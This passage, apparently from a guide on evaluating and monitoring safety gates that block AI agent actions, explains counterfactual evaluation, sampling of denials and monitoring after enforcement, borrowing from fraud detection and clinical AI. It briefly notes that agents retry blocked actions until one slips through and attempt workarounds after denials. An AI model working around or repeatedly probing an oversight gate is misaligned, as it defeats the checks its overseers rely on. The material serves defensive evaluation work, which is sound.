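Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a third remedy, which the online payment company Stripe uses to estimate the accuracy of a fraud model that is already blocking payments. Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments the model would have blocked, then waits to see which ones the cardholders dispute.

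Manapat's worked example uses invented numbers. Of a million payments, the model scores 100,000 above its threshold, and Stripe lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Because Stripe let through one in 20, the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000 above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold and go through as usual. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or about 89%.

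Letting through a uniform 5% of the payments the model would block wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. The company then weights each payment it lets through by one divided by that payment's chance of being let through. It can set a monthly budget for the fraud it accepts this way.

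Adyen, another payment company, similarly lets a very small random share of payments through regardless of the merchant's risk rules, which it calls *Control traffic*. Adyen excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries and payments that it has refused several times in a row. It also keeps control traffic out of manual review, presumably so that a person doesn't block what the experiment let through. The exclusions limit the damage, but the results apply only to eligible payments.

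*Virtual Control Group* (2022), a paper on systems that screen financial transactions, points out that control groups let bad activity in and that regulations or product requirements often rule them out. It also calls the usual alternative, manual labelling, labour-intensive and extremely noisy.

For an action gate, only low-severity, reversible actions should be eligible to be let through despite a flag, and the sample will be small. In the example, the rule on unlisted repositories flagged 313 actions. Some of these pushes could expose code permanently, so suppose that all 313 had been to private repositories. Letting 10% through would give 31 actions. If 30 of them proved acceptable, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of wrong flags would run from 84% to 99%, enough to show that the rule needs work. A gate with ten flags a month would let through only about one action a month, which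 would reveal almost nothing about the rule.

Agents also retry blocked actions. If the program randomly lets through 5% of the actions it would otherwise block, and draws a new random number for every attempt, an agent that proposes the same action 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through. The program should make one draw for each action and target in a session and reuse the result. Adyen deals with the same problem by excluding repeatedly refused payments.

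### When success looks like failure

Blocking also changes the outcomes by which people judge a gate. Hospitals have the same problem when doctors act on a model's alerts. Suppose a model alerts on 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. The model's precision is 40% and it catches 67% of cases. Doctors then treat the patients with alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. The records now show 10 bad outcomes among the 100 and 20 among the rest, so precision seems to be 10% and the model seems to catch only 33% of cases, even though its predictions are as good as before.

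Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured precision was about 65% below its true value and measured sensitivity about 40% below. A hospital relying on those figures might replace a model that was saving lives. The researchers correct the figures by separately estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding those back. In the example, adding back 30 restores the 40% precision. The method recovered the true figures in their simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and they have worked it out only for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient.

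Researchers have also discussed withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, the medical version of Stripe's method. This gives accurate figures, but once doctors rely on a model, patients without its alerts may get worse care. The same objection applies to leaving some users without a gate that everyone else relies on.

The distortion is even greater for a gate, because a block prevents the action completely. If the team counted a flag as correct only when the flagged action caused damage, a perfect gate would have a precision of zero. Reviewers should therefore label a denial by whether the action was authorised, not by whether damage followed.

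*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause harm after deployment even while its measured performance stays good. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. Something similar could happen with a gate if it wrongly denied an action, the agent tried a clumsy workaround, and reviewers took the messy session as proof that the agent had needed stopping.

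### Monitoring after enforcement

According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects requests, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. These metrics are easy to collect and help find a broken rule quickly, but they don't measure whether the gate is missing more than it used to.

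Hospitals that monitor clinical AI face a similar choice between using signals that are easy to collect and measuring performance directly. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, reviewed 39 sources. Only nine reported that anyone had tried the monitoring method in practice, and the one official guideline gave little advice on which measures to use. Some methods track a model's inputs or outputs and need no labels. A shift in either is a reason to investigate, but its relation to accuracy is unpredictable.

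A team therefore needs fresh labels as well: a regular sample of denials, a random sample of allowed actions, and planted cases in between. It should also separate changes in the gate from changes in the agent. One source in the review uses lift, which is precision divided by prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the example gate's precision is 17% and its lift is 172. If a better agent halves the prevalence, precision drops to 9% while lift rises slightly, to 188. The gate has not deteriorated, but its break-even point has doubled to nearly ten false blocks per harm, so a rule that was worth enforcing before may no longer be.

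Comparing the months before and after enforcement doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the agent, the users and the work all change over the same period. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* makes this objection to before-and-after studies in hospitals and recommends randomised studies over them.

Comparing people who use a gate with people who don't has other problems. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a gap that held at every level of severity. But the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and users had chosen their own mode.

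If many users behaved like the engineer at Gusto, who returns to manual checks for production systems, then the manual group contained the work where mistakes do the most damage, which alone could make manual approval look worse. Auto mode could also look worse than it is if people chose it for long, unattended jobs, in which more can go wrong. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, but keen users may adopt new features sooner and may have completed more pull requests anyway.

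The gate may also affect which sessions get flagged. Suppose that in both modes, 63 of every 1,000 flagged sessions contain serious harm. If the safety systems also flagged 1,625 harmless auto mode sessions just because they contained a denial, the auto mode figure would fall to 63 in 2,625, or 2.4%, even though the gate had prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Grading a random sample of all sessions would avoid this problem, and assigning the mode at random would also remove the bias from users choosing their own mode.

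### Changes that call for a new shadow run

The estimates used to decide whether to enforce apply only to the agent, gate, tools and policy that were tested. Changing any of these makes some of the estimates out of date.

| Change | What it can alter | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Prevalence, the kinds of action proposed, reactions to denials | The new agent on a small share of work, with fresh labels |
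| New gate model or prompt | Both error rates, and the delay | The new gate in shadow mode beside the old one |
| New tool or data source | Which actions exist, and which of them reach the gate | Rules for that tool in shadow mode, with a person approving its riskier actions |
| New policy | Which actions count as acceptable | Old labels revised under the new policy, then the new rules in shadow mode |

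In most of these cases the old gate can keep blocking while the new one runs in shadow mode, so users stay protected. This gives weaker evidence than the first shadow run did, because the old gate's denials affect the rest of each session, and there is no record of what would have happened if the new gate had been blocking instead. The two gates can be compared fairly only up to the first action on which they disagree.

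The length of the new run should depend on the change. Adding one storage bucket to the trusted list may need only a replay of recent actions and two planted cases, one the gate should now allow and one it should still block. A new agent model justifies repeating most of the original work.

A vendor can update a hosted gate at any time without any action by the team, and Anthropic has already replaced the model behind auto mode's classifier once. A team that relies on a hosted gate should log its version with every verdict, if the vendor supplies it, and run the planted cases through it every day. If the gate starts letting through a case it used to block, and keeps doing so when the team repeats the case, the old error rates no longer apply.
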